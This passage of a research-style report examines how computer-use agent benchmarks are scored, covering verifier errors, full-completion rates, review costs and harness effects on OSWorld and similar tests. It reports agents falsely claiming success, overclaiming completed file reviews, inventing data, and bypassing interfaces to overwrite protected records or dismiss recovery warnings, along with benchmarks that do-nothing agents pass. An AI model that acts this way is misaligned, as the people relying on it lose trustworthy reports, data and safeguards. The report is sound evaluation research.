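The experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. All three methods graded the same runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain the disagreement. Answer style may be one cause, because an agent that replies with a bare name will pass an exact match more often than one that answers in full sentences, even if both are equally good at finding the answer.

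### Stricter judges

Judging models have improved since then, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much their design matters. The paper's verifier first writes criteria from the task alone, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, gives them more weight than the agent's claims, and separately checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

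Rosset and colleagues compared the new verifier with two older judges on two sets of human-labelled runs, 246 in all. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed 45% of the real failures in the first set and 60% in the second. Another judge, WebJudge, passed 22% and 40%, and the new verifier passed 1% and 8%. But the new verifier also rejected nearly a third of the real successes. Giving the WebVoyager judge a stronger model, GPT-5.2, reduced the share of real failures it passed in the first set from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of real successes it rejected from 24% to 44%.

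The choice of judge can change a headline score considerably. An agent based on GPT-5 scored 90.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the new one. The older judge is probably too generous and the newer one too strict, so the true figure is likely somewhere in between.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in Lù and colleagues' collection had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures. Under their guidelines, an agent may round $5.95 to $6 but may not buy an unrequested warranty, and booking through a different website from the one the user named is acceptable in most cases. Other reviewers could reasonably decide these cases differently. Measuring a verifier's accuracy therefore requires first deciding what the user would have accepted.

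### Passing without doing the task

The most obvious false passes come from agents that do nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the request is deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and so scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

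Zhu and colleagues drew on such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. Outcome validity means the verifier accepts a result if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The empty replies violate task validity, because refusing an impossible request should require knowledge of the airline's rules. For database checks, the checklist recommends allowing for every valid end state, checking records that should stay unchanged as well as those that should change, and making the required change complex enough that an agent can't produce it by accident.

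Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. They estimated that WebArena's scoring overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because its judging model accepted empty replies to impossible tasks. OSWorld understated performance because websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

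Later benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) reports tests in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed results to official verifiers. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the checks on 57 of 146 tasks were too weak. On 24 of them, the database comparison accepted an agent that did nothing. On the other 33, the verifier rejected inaction but accepted a result that was close but wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional computer tasks, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

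Designers can repair many of these faults. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 of WebArena's tasks and replaced its text rules with a majority vote of five judging models. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, and its revised benchmark requires answers in a fixed format and checks the underlying database when a task involves changing data. The revision reduced false failures by about 11% for the one agent tested. But scores on the repaired versions are not directly comparable with the old ones, as is also the case with the revisions of OSWorld 2.0.

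### Verifiers that check too little

A verifier can also work as designed and still miss most of what matters. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records to a simulated cloud storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file in the right format arrives in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts that passed all six tests. One uploaded five invented users, one uploaded only the first row of the file, and one scrambled every email address.

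To make such omissions visible, Hua and colleagues propose that every benchmark of knowledge work report four things:

- The represented activity is the kind of work that the task stands for. They offer a list of 18 activities, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping, which they derived from O*NET, a US database of occupations.
- The tested setting is the materials, tools and role that the agent receives, and the stage of the work at which it starts.
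- The required work product is what the work must leave behind for the next person or system to use.
- The evaluated result is the part of that product that the score covers.

If a verifier doesn't check a requirement stated in the task or the benchmark's own claims, Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap, which the designers should fix. If the requirement comes only from how a real workplace would use the result, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the benchmark claims, but it doesn't support broader conclusions. The upload task has an evaluation gap because its instructions say to upload the records in the file. An additional test that compared the uploaded rows with the file rejected all three faulty scripts and accepted the correct one.

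Hua and colleagues then read the test code for all 25 public APEX-SWE tasks that involve connecting different systems. In 12 tasks, the tests verified everything in the deliverable that should have come from the source data. In ten they verified only some of it, and in three none of it. An agent could therefore alter the data in those 13 tasks and still pass. Hua and colleagues confirmed this for two of the tasks by running faulty scripts and inferred it from the code for the rest. In one of those two, a script passed all 14 tests with an empty table, having never contacted the help-desk system whose tickets it was supposed to archive.

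The share of 13 in 25 comes from programming tasks, so it is not an estimate for browser benchmarks. It counts tasks whose tests would miss altered data, not how often agents actually alter data. The pattern among the tasks is still relevant to office work. Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 produced collections of records, while ten of the 12 with full checks produced a single record or value. Checking that a monthly report agrees with several hundred invoices is much harder than checking every field of one new user account. Incomplete checks may therefore become more common as browser benchmarks move from single forms to longer workflows.

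### The four fields applied to a browser task

The WorkArena++ task of removing duplicate lines from an expense list shows how the four fields work for a browser agent.

| Field | Expense task |
|---|---|
| Represented activity | Record-keeping |
| Tested setting | A ServiceNow expense list, a new user account and a message that lists the steps |
| Required work product | A list without the duplicates, in which every other expense is intact |
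| Evaluated result | The duplicates are gone; the verifier may not check the other expenses |

The last entry is tentative. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a bug report, based on reading WorkArena's code, that the benchmark's check on deleted records would also accept the deletion of unrelated ones. If that check applies here, an agent that emptied the whole list would pass. This would be an evaluation gap, because an instruction to delete the duplicates implies keeping the other expenses. An auditor might also want a note of which lines the agent deleted and why, but the task doesn't mention one, so its absence is a scope boundary.

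Lù and colleagues' results suggest that false passes are more common on longer workflows like this one. Their experts agreed with every pass on the basic WorkArena tasks but with only 83.3% of passes on WorkArena++.

A stricter verifier would compare the entire list before and after the run. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, includes such a check for tasks that imply nothing else should change. But business software also changes records automatically, for example by updating a total or the time of the last edit, and a verifier that treated these changes as damage would reject correct work.

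## Partial credit, full completion and the cost of checking

Even an accurate score can mislead readers about how much work an agent has finished. On SaaS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Someone who wants to use the agent also needs to know how often it would complete the same task again and how long an employee would take to find and fix its mistakes.

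### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has N checks, and the agent passes each one with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. The chance that it passes the first two is p × p, and the chance that it passes all of them is

P(full completion) = pᴺ

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 95% of its checks. It would complete about 54% of tasks with 12 checks (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). To complete 90% of these tasks, it would have to pass about 99.1% of its checks (0.90^(1/12) ≈ 0.991), failing fewer than one in a hundred. Full completion can therefore rise quickly once agents are already fairly accurate. Raising the pass rate per check from 95% to 99% would raise the completion rate from 54% to 89%.

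The formula helps to explain why full completion is so much rarer than partial success, but it does not fit the SaaS-Bench results. If Opus 4.7 had a 0.439 probability of passing each check, it would complete a task with ten checks about once in 3,800 attempts (0.439¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003). Most SaaS-Bench tasks have at least ten checks, so it would probably have completed none of the 106 tasks, but it completed four.

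One reason is that some tasks are easier than others. The average score was 65% on tasks with six or fewer checks. At that rate, an agent would complete about 7.5% of six-check tasks even if the checks were independent (0.65⁶), so a few short, easy tasks could account for much of the difference.

The other reason is that failures within a task tend to cluster. An agent that passes each of five checks 95% of the time will pass all five 77% of the time if the checks are independent. If the checks all depend on the same customer record, and so pass or fail together, it will pass all five 95% of the time. For the same average score, an agent whose failures cluster therefore completes more tasks in full. Shi and colleagues also found that every model they examined did worse on later checks than on earlier ones, so p is not constant even within a task.

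A checkpoint score therefore doesn't determine the full-completion rate. An agent that scores 44% could have passed 44% of the checks on every task and completed none, or completed 44% of the tasks and failed every check on the rest. The ratio of partial credit to full completion also varies by benchmark. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 53.3% partial credit and 21.2% full completion for its largest model on OSWorld 2.0, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. For Opus 4.7 on SaaS-Bench, the ratio is more than 11 to 1.

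Requiring every check to pass also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If each check independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, a flawless agent would pass only about 86% of tasks with 15 checks.

### Two failed tasks

In SaaS-Bench's expense-claim task, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 16 of 20 points. It entered the right amounts but dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March. At step 124 of 210, it noticed the wrong date and opened the bill to correct it. It then moved on to the payment without checking whether the correction had worked, and ticked the bill off its to-do list. Its final report described the bill as "dated 2026-03-20", but the date in the database was still 19 March.

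A bill dated one day early would do little harm in most companies, unless the two dates fell in different accounting periods. The false report is more serious, because an employee who trusted it would have no reason to open the bill.

The second task involved the accounts for a client called Arcturus Digital. The agent entered both the company's name and that of its contact, Elena Vasquez, in BigCapital's customer form, and the program created an individual customer under her name. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that customer. The verifier searched for a customer called Arcturus Digital and found none. This check was worth one of the task's 33 points, but four other checks, worth nine points in total, depended on the same record and also failed. Before moving on, the agent had looked at a balance report that listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)"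 with the expected balance of $55,000, and it took this as confirmation. An employee glancing at the report might well have done the same.

The agent lost two points for the wrong date and ten for the wrong customer type, though each was a single mistake. The customer type might take a minute to fix if BigCapital lets users convert a customer from one type to the other, but much longer if someone had to enter every invoice again. Because the points lost don't measure repair time, a checkpoint score is a poor guide to how much of an employee's time the agent has saved.

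### Repeated attempts

Because an agent's results can vary so much between attempts at the same task, researchers sometimes run each task several times. They use two similar-looking measures to summarise the results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the standard estimates are

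pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 32%. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these estimates assume that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. That is true in a test environment that resets, but not in a company's live accounts.

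Pass@k is useful when someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the others, as programmers can when they have automatic tests. It is much less useful for paying invoices, where a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong supplier. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs one with a high pass^k.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and IT support requests. The agents talked to a simulated customer or employee and used software tools instead of a browser. To pass, they had to make every required change to the database and no others.

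| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

(The last column counts only tasks with 20 successes. Li and colleagues report somewhat higher pass^20 figures for most models, because they use the estimate (c/n)ᵏ, which gives some credit to a task that an agent passed 19 times.)

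GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra passed 231 of the tasks in every trial, while Kimi passed only 68. A company that ran enough trials to learn which kinds of work Astra always gets right could give it that work and leave the rest to staff. Kimi can do nearly every task some of the time, so it would need supervision on almost all of them.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated user rather than the models. In an automatic audit by Li and colleagues, 10.4% of the simulated user's replies to GPT-5.4 contained claims that the task did not support, compared with 1.7% of its replies to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed with the audit's verdicts, but errors by the simulated user could still have caused some of GPT-5.4's failures.

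Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a similar gap. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found that an agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of OSWorld's tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Vague instructions were part of the problem. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make clearer what the verifier would accept, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Employees also misunderstand vague requests, but they can usually ask for clarification.

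Retrying helps less than one might expect. With the original instructions, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of single attempts but failed all ten attempts at about a fifth of the tasks. If its attempts were independent, it would almost certainly complete any given task at least once in ten attempts. On SaaS-Bench, keeping the best of three attempts raised the average checkpoint score of four models by only about eight points.

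*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found that coding agents can repeat the same mistake across attempts. For 19 of 50 software bugs, GPT-5 submitted a fix on all five attempts, and none of the fixes passed the tests. Its wrong fixes for the same bug also tended to be similar. Running an agent several times and accepting the most common answer would therefore miss many of its errors.

### False reports of success

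Checking an agent's work would take much less effort if the agent reliably reported its own failures. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 OSWorld tasks. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 31% of them and reported failure 142 times. The stronger one, based on qwen3.7-plus, completed 80.3% and never reported failure. Its reports of success were right 80.7% of the time, barely above its overall success rate, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from them about which tasks to check. Two agents are too few to establish that better ones are generally worse at reporting failure, but a high success rate clearly does not make an agent's reports informative.

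Agents also tend to believe what a web page displays. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 519 tasks on seven copied websites. They ran each task once normally and once with an added obstacle, such as a slow response or a message confirming a change that the server had not saved. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an order, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. When the six main agents declared a run with an obstacle finished, they had failed between 54% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues chose the obstacles to make the tasks harder, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary office work. But they made sure that a competent user could notice and get around each obstacle. The obstacles lowered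 people's first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, and lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

False reports of success may be less common when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failures on τ²-bench. The agent falsely reported success in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

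Coding agents also overstate their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded its changes somewhere the request wasn't tracking.

A second agent could do the checking to reduce human review, but it may not do all the work it reports either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, including a software team's backlog and a set of mathematical proofs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though all of them would have fitted in its working memory. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often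 as agents that had looked at every file.

A company also can't rely on simple signs that a run went well. Across 12 of the models that Li and colleagues tested, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed at least one record. Someone would have to find these failures and perhaps undo the changes.

### When an agent saves time

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to review as well as on how often it succeeds. Suppose a task takes an employee H minutes, reviewing the agent's attempt takes V minutes, the agent succeeds with probability s, and the reviewer catches a share d of its failures. If the employee redoes each of those tasks from scratch, the average human time per task is

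T = V + d × (1 − s) × H

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, considers a similar arrangement, in which an expert tries the model first and does the work themselves if the result is unsatisfactory.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a median human time of about 96 minutes for OSWorld 2.0's tasks. Suppose a review of a 96-minute task takes 15 minutes and the agent succeeds 70% of the time. If the reviewer catches every failure, the average human time is 15 + 0.30 × 96 = 43.8 minutes, a saving of 54%. The review time and success rate are invented for illustration, and the calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions.

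If the reviewer catches only 80% of the failures, the average falls to 15 + 0.24 × 96 = 38.0 minutes. The apparent saving grows to 60% only because the employee doesn't redo the failures that the reviewer missed, so the company delivers 6% of its tasks with an error (0.30 × 0.20).

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes dividing the time an agent saves by the number of additional errors it causes. The result is the correction time per error at which the agent stops saving time overall. Here the agent saves 58 minutes and causes 0.06 errors per task, assuming the employee would have made none, so it saves time overall if an error takes less than about 16 hours to correct. That is probably true of a mislabelled expense, but not of a payment that ends in a lawsuit.

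A longer review would catch more errors, with diminishing returns. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If a 15-minute review finds 80% of failures, κ is about 9.3 minutes, and finding 95% takes about 28 minutes.

| Arrangement | Human time per task | Tasks delivered with an error |
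|---|---|---|
| Employee works alone | 96 minutes | 0% (assumed) |
| 15-minute review, every failure caught | 43.8 minutes | 0% |
| 15-minute review, 80% caught | 38.0 minutes | 6% |
| 28-minute review, 95% caught | 55.3 minutes | 1.5% |

Under this model, no review of finite length catches every failure, so the second row is an ideal. The longer review takes an extra 17 minutes per task and prevents 4.5 errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth the time if an error wastes more than about six and a half hours. The longer review may also be more realistic. Using GDPval's figures, Lijo calculates that review time would limit the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if its work were perfect. At the same ratio, a 96-minute task would take about 27 minutes to review.

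The formula also shows that, if the reviewer catches every failure, the agent saves time only when its success rate s is greater than V/H, about 16% for a 15-minute review. An agent that completed 3.8% of tasks, the best rate on SaaS-Bench, would raise the average time from 96 to 107 minutes. At 27.3%, the rate GPT-5.6 Sol reached on OSWorld 2.0, the average would be 85 minutes, a saving of about 12%.

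These estimates assume that a failed attempt is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. An employee who found the wrong date on the expense claim would correct it, not start again. If repairs took 30 minutes on average, even the agent that completed 3.8% of tasks would reduce the human time to about 44 minutes. That is almost the same as with the agent that succeeds 70% of the time but whose failures have to be redone. But an agent that scattered wrong entries across three programs could leave the employee with more work than the original task. Benchmarks could settle much of this by timing people as they repair failed attempts, which would measure the value of partial success better than a weighted count of checks.

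Reviewers may also check too little if they overestimate an agent. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked nine figures in each of a series of short financial briefs. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may behave differently, but an employee who has approved dozens of good results in a row will be tempted to skim the next one.

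A company would need a lot of evidence before it stopped checking an agent's work altogether. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, it would have to check about 300 results and find no failures. Even an agent that completed all 106 SaaS-Bench tasks on its first attempt could, at the same confidence level, have a failure rate of up to 2.8% on similar tasks.

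## How interface, surrounding software and training change scores

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the harness, the step limit, the actions the agent may take and the version of the tasks. The third premise in the argument from benchmark scores to the automation of work is that these choices affect scores less than the agent's ability does. OSWorld is a good test of this premise because several organisations have run the same models on it under different conditions.

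### From two-minute tasks to long workflows

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. By mid-2026, agents had little room left to improve on the test. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified edition. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%.

The median task in *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, takes about 48 times as long. The agent can use 31 simulated web services, including email, a bank and a team chat. In one task, the user asks in a single sentence for help with an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, find the receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and recover the employee's details from an old report. A new email then changes the claim, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.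 The agent can put such questions to a simulated user, played by an AI model that knows only a fixed set of facts about each task.

This resembles a real request from a colleague much more than WorkArena's forms do, but the most lifelike features are rare. The situation changes midway in only ten of the 108 tasks, and the agent must consult the user in only six.

In the first tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

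The designers found that agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code, but lost track of the overall task. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and the agent kept following the old rule. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. All the agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

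Other failures had more to do with the set-up. One booking page has a pop-up advertisement that keeps moving. The agent tries to close it by clicking where the button appeared in the screenshot, but by then the button has moved. A harness that let the model select the button by an identifier, as BrowserGym does, might solve the problem without changing the model.

### Which OSWorld scores can be compared

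In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This score includes partial credit, so it should be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. Comparing it with the 20.6% full-completion rate that Opus 4.8 reached in June would wrongly suggest a more than threefold improvement in three months. Even the partial-score comparison is inexact, because OpenAI used an August revision of the tasks and ran only the subset that works without internet access. OpenAI did not publish a full-completion rate.

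Other results give a rough idea of what that rate might be:

| System | Conditions | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June version, run by the designers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Run by Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | August version, Meta's harness | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Run by Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August version, offline subset | 72.6% | Not published |
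| Simular Sai | Run by Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August version with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August version with further fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The systems with partial scores of 67% to 78% completed 28% to 42% of the tasks, so Astra's rate is probably in that range. Most of these figures come from a table kept by Steel.dev, which warns against mixing results from different versions.

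Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 39.6% for the same model, after fixes to the tasks and the grading scripts. This gap of about eight points is much larger than the two points that separate Opus 5 from Fable 5.1 under identical conditions. The higher figure may well be more accurate, since a fix that stops a script from rejecting correct work should raise the score. But anyone who compared Snorkel's figure for Opus 5 with Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 would greatly overestimate the progress from one model to the next.

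The latest scores are for another revision, OSWorld 2.1. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported partial-credit scores on the offline subset of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 leads by 9.8 points on this version, but by 16.7 points against Astra's original 72.6%, which came from an earlier version. Anthropic's comparison does not include full-completion scores.

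### Step limits and the cost of a finished task

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 scores either more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.7 or about the same, depending on the step limit the testers choose. OSWorld 2.0 tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. At 150 steps, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* lists GPT-5.5 with 46.7% partial credit and Opus 4.7 with 20.3%. At 500 steps, they have 49.5% and 49.1%. Over the same range, GPT-5.5's full-completion rate stays at 13.0%, while Opus 4.7's rises from 4.6% to 13.9%.

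The step limit also allowed GPT-5.5 more actions than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step, such as clicking a field, typing a value and pressing Enter, while Opus 4.7 sent one action and then waited for the next screenshot. When the designers let Opus 4.7 batch its actions too, it made an average of 597 tool calls in 161 steps. Its full-completion rate at the 500-step limit rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, but its partial score hardly changed.

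An employer would care less about steps than about money and time. The average cost of a completed task is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / completion rate

Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $351 per completed task for Opus 4.8 ($72.40 / 0.206) and about $196 for GPT-5.5 ($25.50 / 0.130). Opus 4.8 scored higher but cost more per completed task. A later agent from the company Simular combines a neural network with rule-based software. It cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.3% of the tasks, or about $56 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of reviewing the attempts.

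### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence on how the harness changes scores comes from *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of tasks on copies of real websites. The researchers ran four general-purpose models on its 306 test tasks in two harnesses. In the graphical harness, the model looked at screenshots and used browser actions such as clicking and typing. The other harness was OpenCode, an open-source program for AI coding agents, and the researchers added tools to it for operating the interface.

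| Model | Graphical harness | OpenCode with interface tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 1.0% | −25.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 79.7% | +52.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.8% | 57.4% | +20.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 83.0% | −3.7 points |

In the graphical harness, GPT-5.5 scores no better than GPT-4.1, which was released a year earlier, and about 60 points below Astra. In OpenCode, it trails Astra by only 3.3 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Qwen, a much smaller model, beats GPT-5.5 in one harness and trails it by 22 points in the other.

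When an AI agent judged the same runs, GPT-5.5 still passed only 27.4% of the tasks in the graphical harness, compared with 90.7% in OpenCode, so a faulty verifier does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that GPT-5.5 tends to work through code. On OSWorld 2.0, it spent 78% of its effort on programs, files and programming interfaces, which a harness limited to browser actions does not allow. The graphical harness's 30-step limit may also have lowered its score. The researchers did not test either explanation.

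A simple breakdown shows how much of the variation comes from the models themselves. Each score can be written as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + match

where the match is how much better or worse a model does in a particular harness than the other three terms predict. The eight scores average 49.7%. GPT-5.5 is 3.6 points above that average across both harnesses, and the graphical harness is 5.5 points below it across all models, so the prediction for GPT-5.5 in the graphical harness is 47.8%. It actually scored 26.9%, so the match is about −21 points.

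Across the whole table, the models account for about 72% of the variation (measured by squared differences), the match between model and harness for 24%, and the average effect of the harness for the rest. But GPT-4.1 is so much weaker than the others that it inflates the models' share. Without it, the models account for half of the variation, and the harness and the match for about a quarter each. These shares are rough because they come from only three or four models. They suggest that a very large gap between two models usually reflects a real difference in ability, while a ranking of similar models may hold only for the harness used to test them.

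The choice of harness can also affect stronger models' scores. Astra did equally well in both of WebHarbor's harnesses, but its results varied widely on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model earned that score in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in a neutral one. According to OpenAI, its harness changes two settings to match real-world use better, and neither change is aimed at the test. If that is true, the higher score is the better guide to what OpenAI's customers can expect, but it is still not comparable with the scores of models that ran in the neutral harness.

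Less visible parts of the set-up can also lower a score by several points. On Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, the official software produced no record for 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs, and the leaderboard counted them as failures. This explains most of the difference between the official score of 76.2% and the 79.9% that Anthropic measured. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with its safety filters on, and gave it zero on any task where a filter intervened. Customers would run into the same filters, so a forecast of what the product can do should include the zeros, though they make the score understate the model's own ability.

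### Working through code instead of the screen

The research group Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, need only a terminal, in which the user types commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. Nearly half of the test is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent can find its way around a screen, although people tend to assume that computer-use scores measure skill with a mouse and keyboard.

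Agents also take such shortcuts on the newer test. *OSWorld 2.0* reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. In about 14%, they extracted hidden data from an application.

Some shortcuts did damage. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In another run, an agent repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. The visible interface often enforces a company's rules, for example by blocking users from saving an invoice without an approval, so an agent that bypasses the interface may also bypass the rules.

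*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang et al., 2025) compared how people and agents did the same work in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents relied overwhelmingly on programs, even for visual tasks such as design, while people mostly used the graphical interface of ordinary applications. The agents' work was worse, and they sometimes hid the problems by inventing data, but they finished 88.3% faster and cost at least 90% less. Those savings came from using programs in ways that a strict browser-only test forbids.

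Forbidding agents from using code makes sense when a test measures how well they operate browsers, because code can let them pass without that skill. But if the test is used to estimate how much work agents could take over, the ban can make the estimate far too low, as GPT-5.5's two scores on WebHarbor show.

A browser-only score is the right one when an employer can give an agent access only through a browser. A supplier's ordering portal or a government website may have no programming interface, and a company's security staff may reasonably refuse to let an agent run code on a machine that holds customer records. Finding out how much office work falls under such restrictions would require studying companies, because no benchmark can measure it. Benchmark designers could at least report both scores, as *WebHarbor* does, so that readers can choose the one that fits their workplace.

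### AutomationBench and work without a browser

AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, comes close to testing whether the browser is the main obstacle for agents. If it is, they should do very well here, because they work in a simulated company's applications through APIs and never see a screen. The tasks follow patterns in the workflows of Zapier's customers, in sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources. The agent gets one instruction in plain language, searches for the APIs it needs, and makes dozens of calls to them, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. It also has to follow the company's written policies and ignore distracting information that the designers planted. An attempt passes only if every check on the final records succeeds.

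In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31.4% of the tasks. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model in Anthropic's comparison, had reached 53.9%. It still failed nearly half the tasks despite having direct access to every system, so much of the difficulty of office work must come from things other than access, such as finding the right record, applying a policy correctly or noticing that one step affects another.

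The same comparison includes the agents' OSWorld 2.1 scores:

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 (offline subset, partial credit) | AutomationBench (all checks passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 41.4% |

The levels are not comparable, because one column gives partial credit and the other does not. The rankings are comparable, and they differ. Fable 5.1 is two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on OSWorld and more than 22 points behind it on AutomationBench. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is

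ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2

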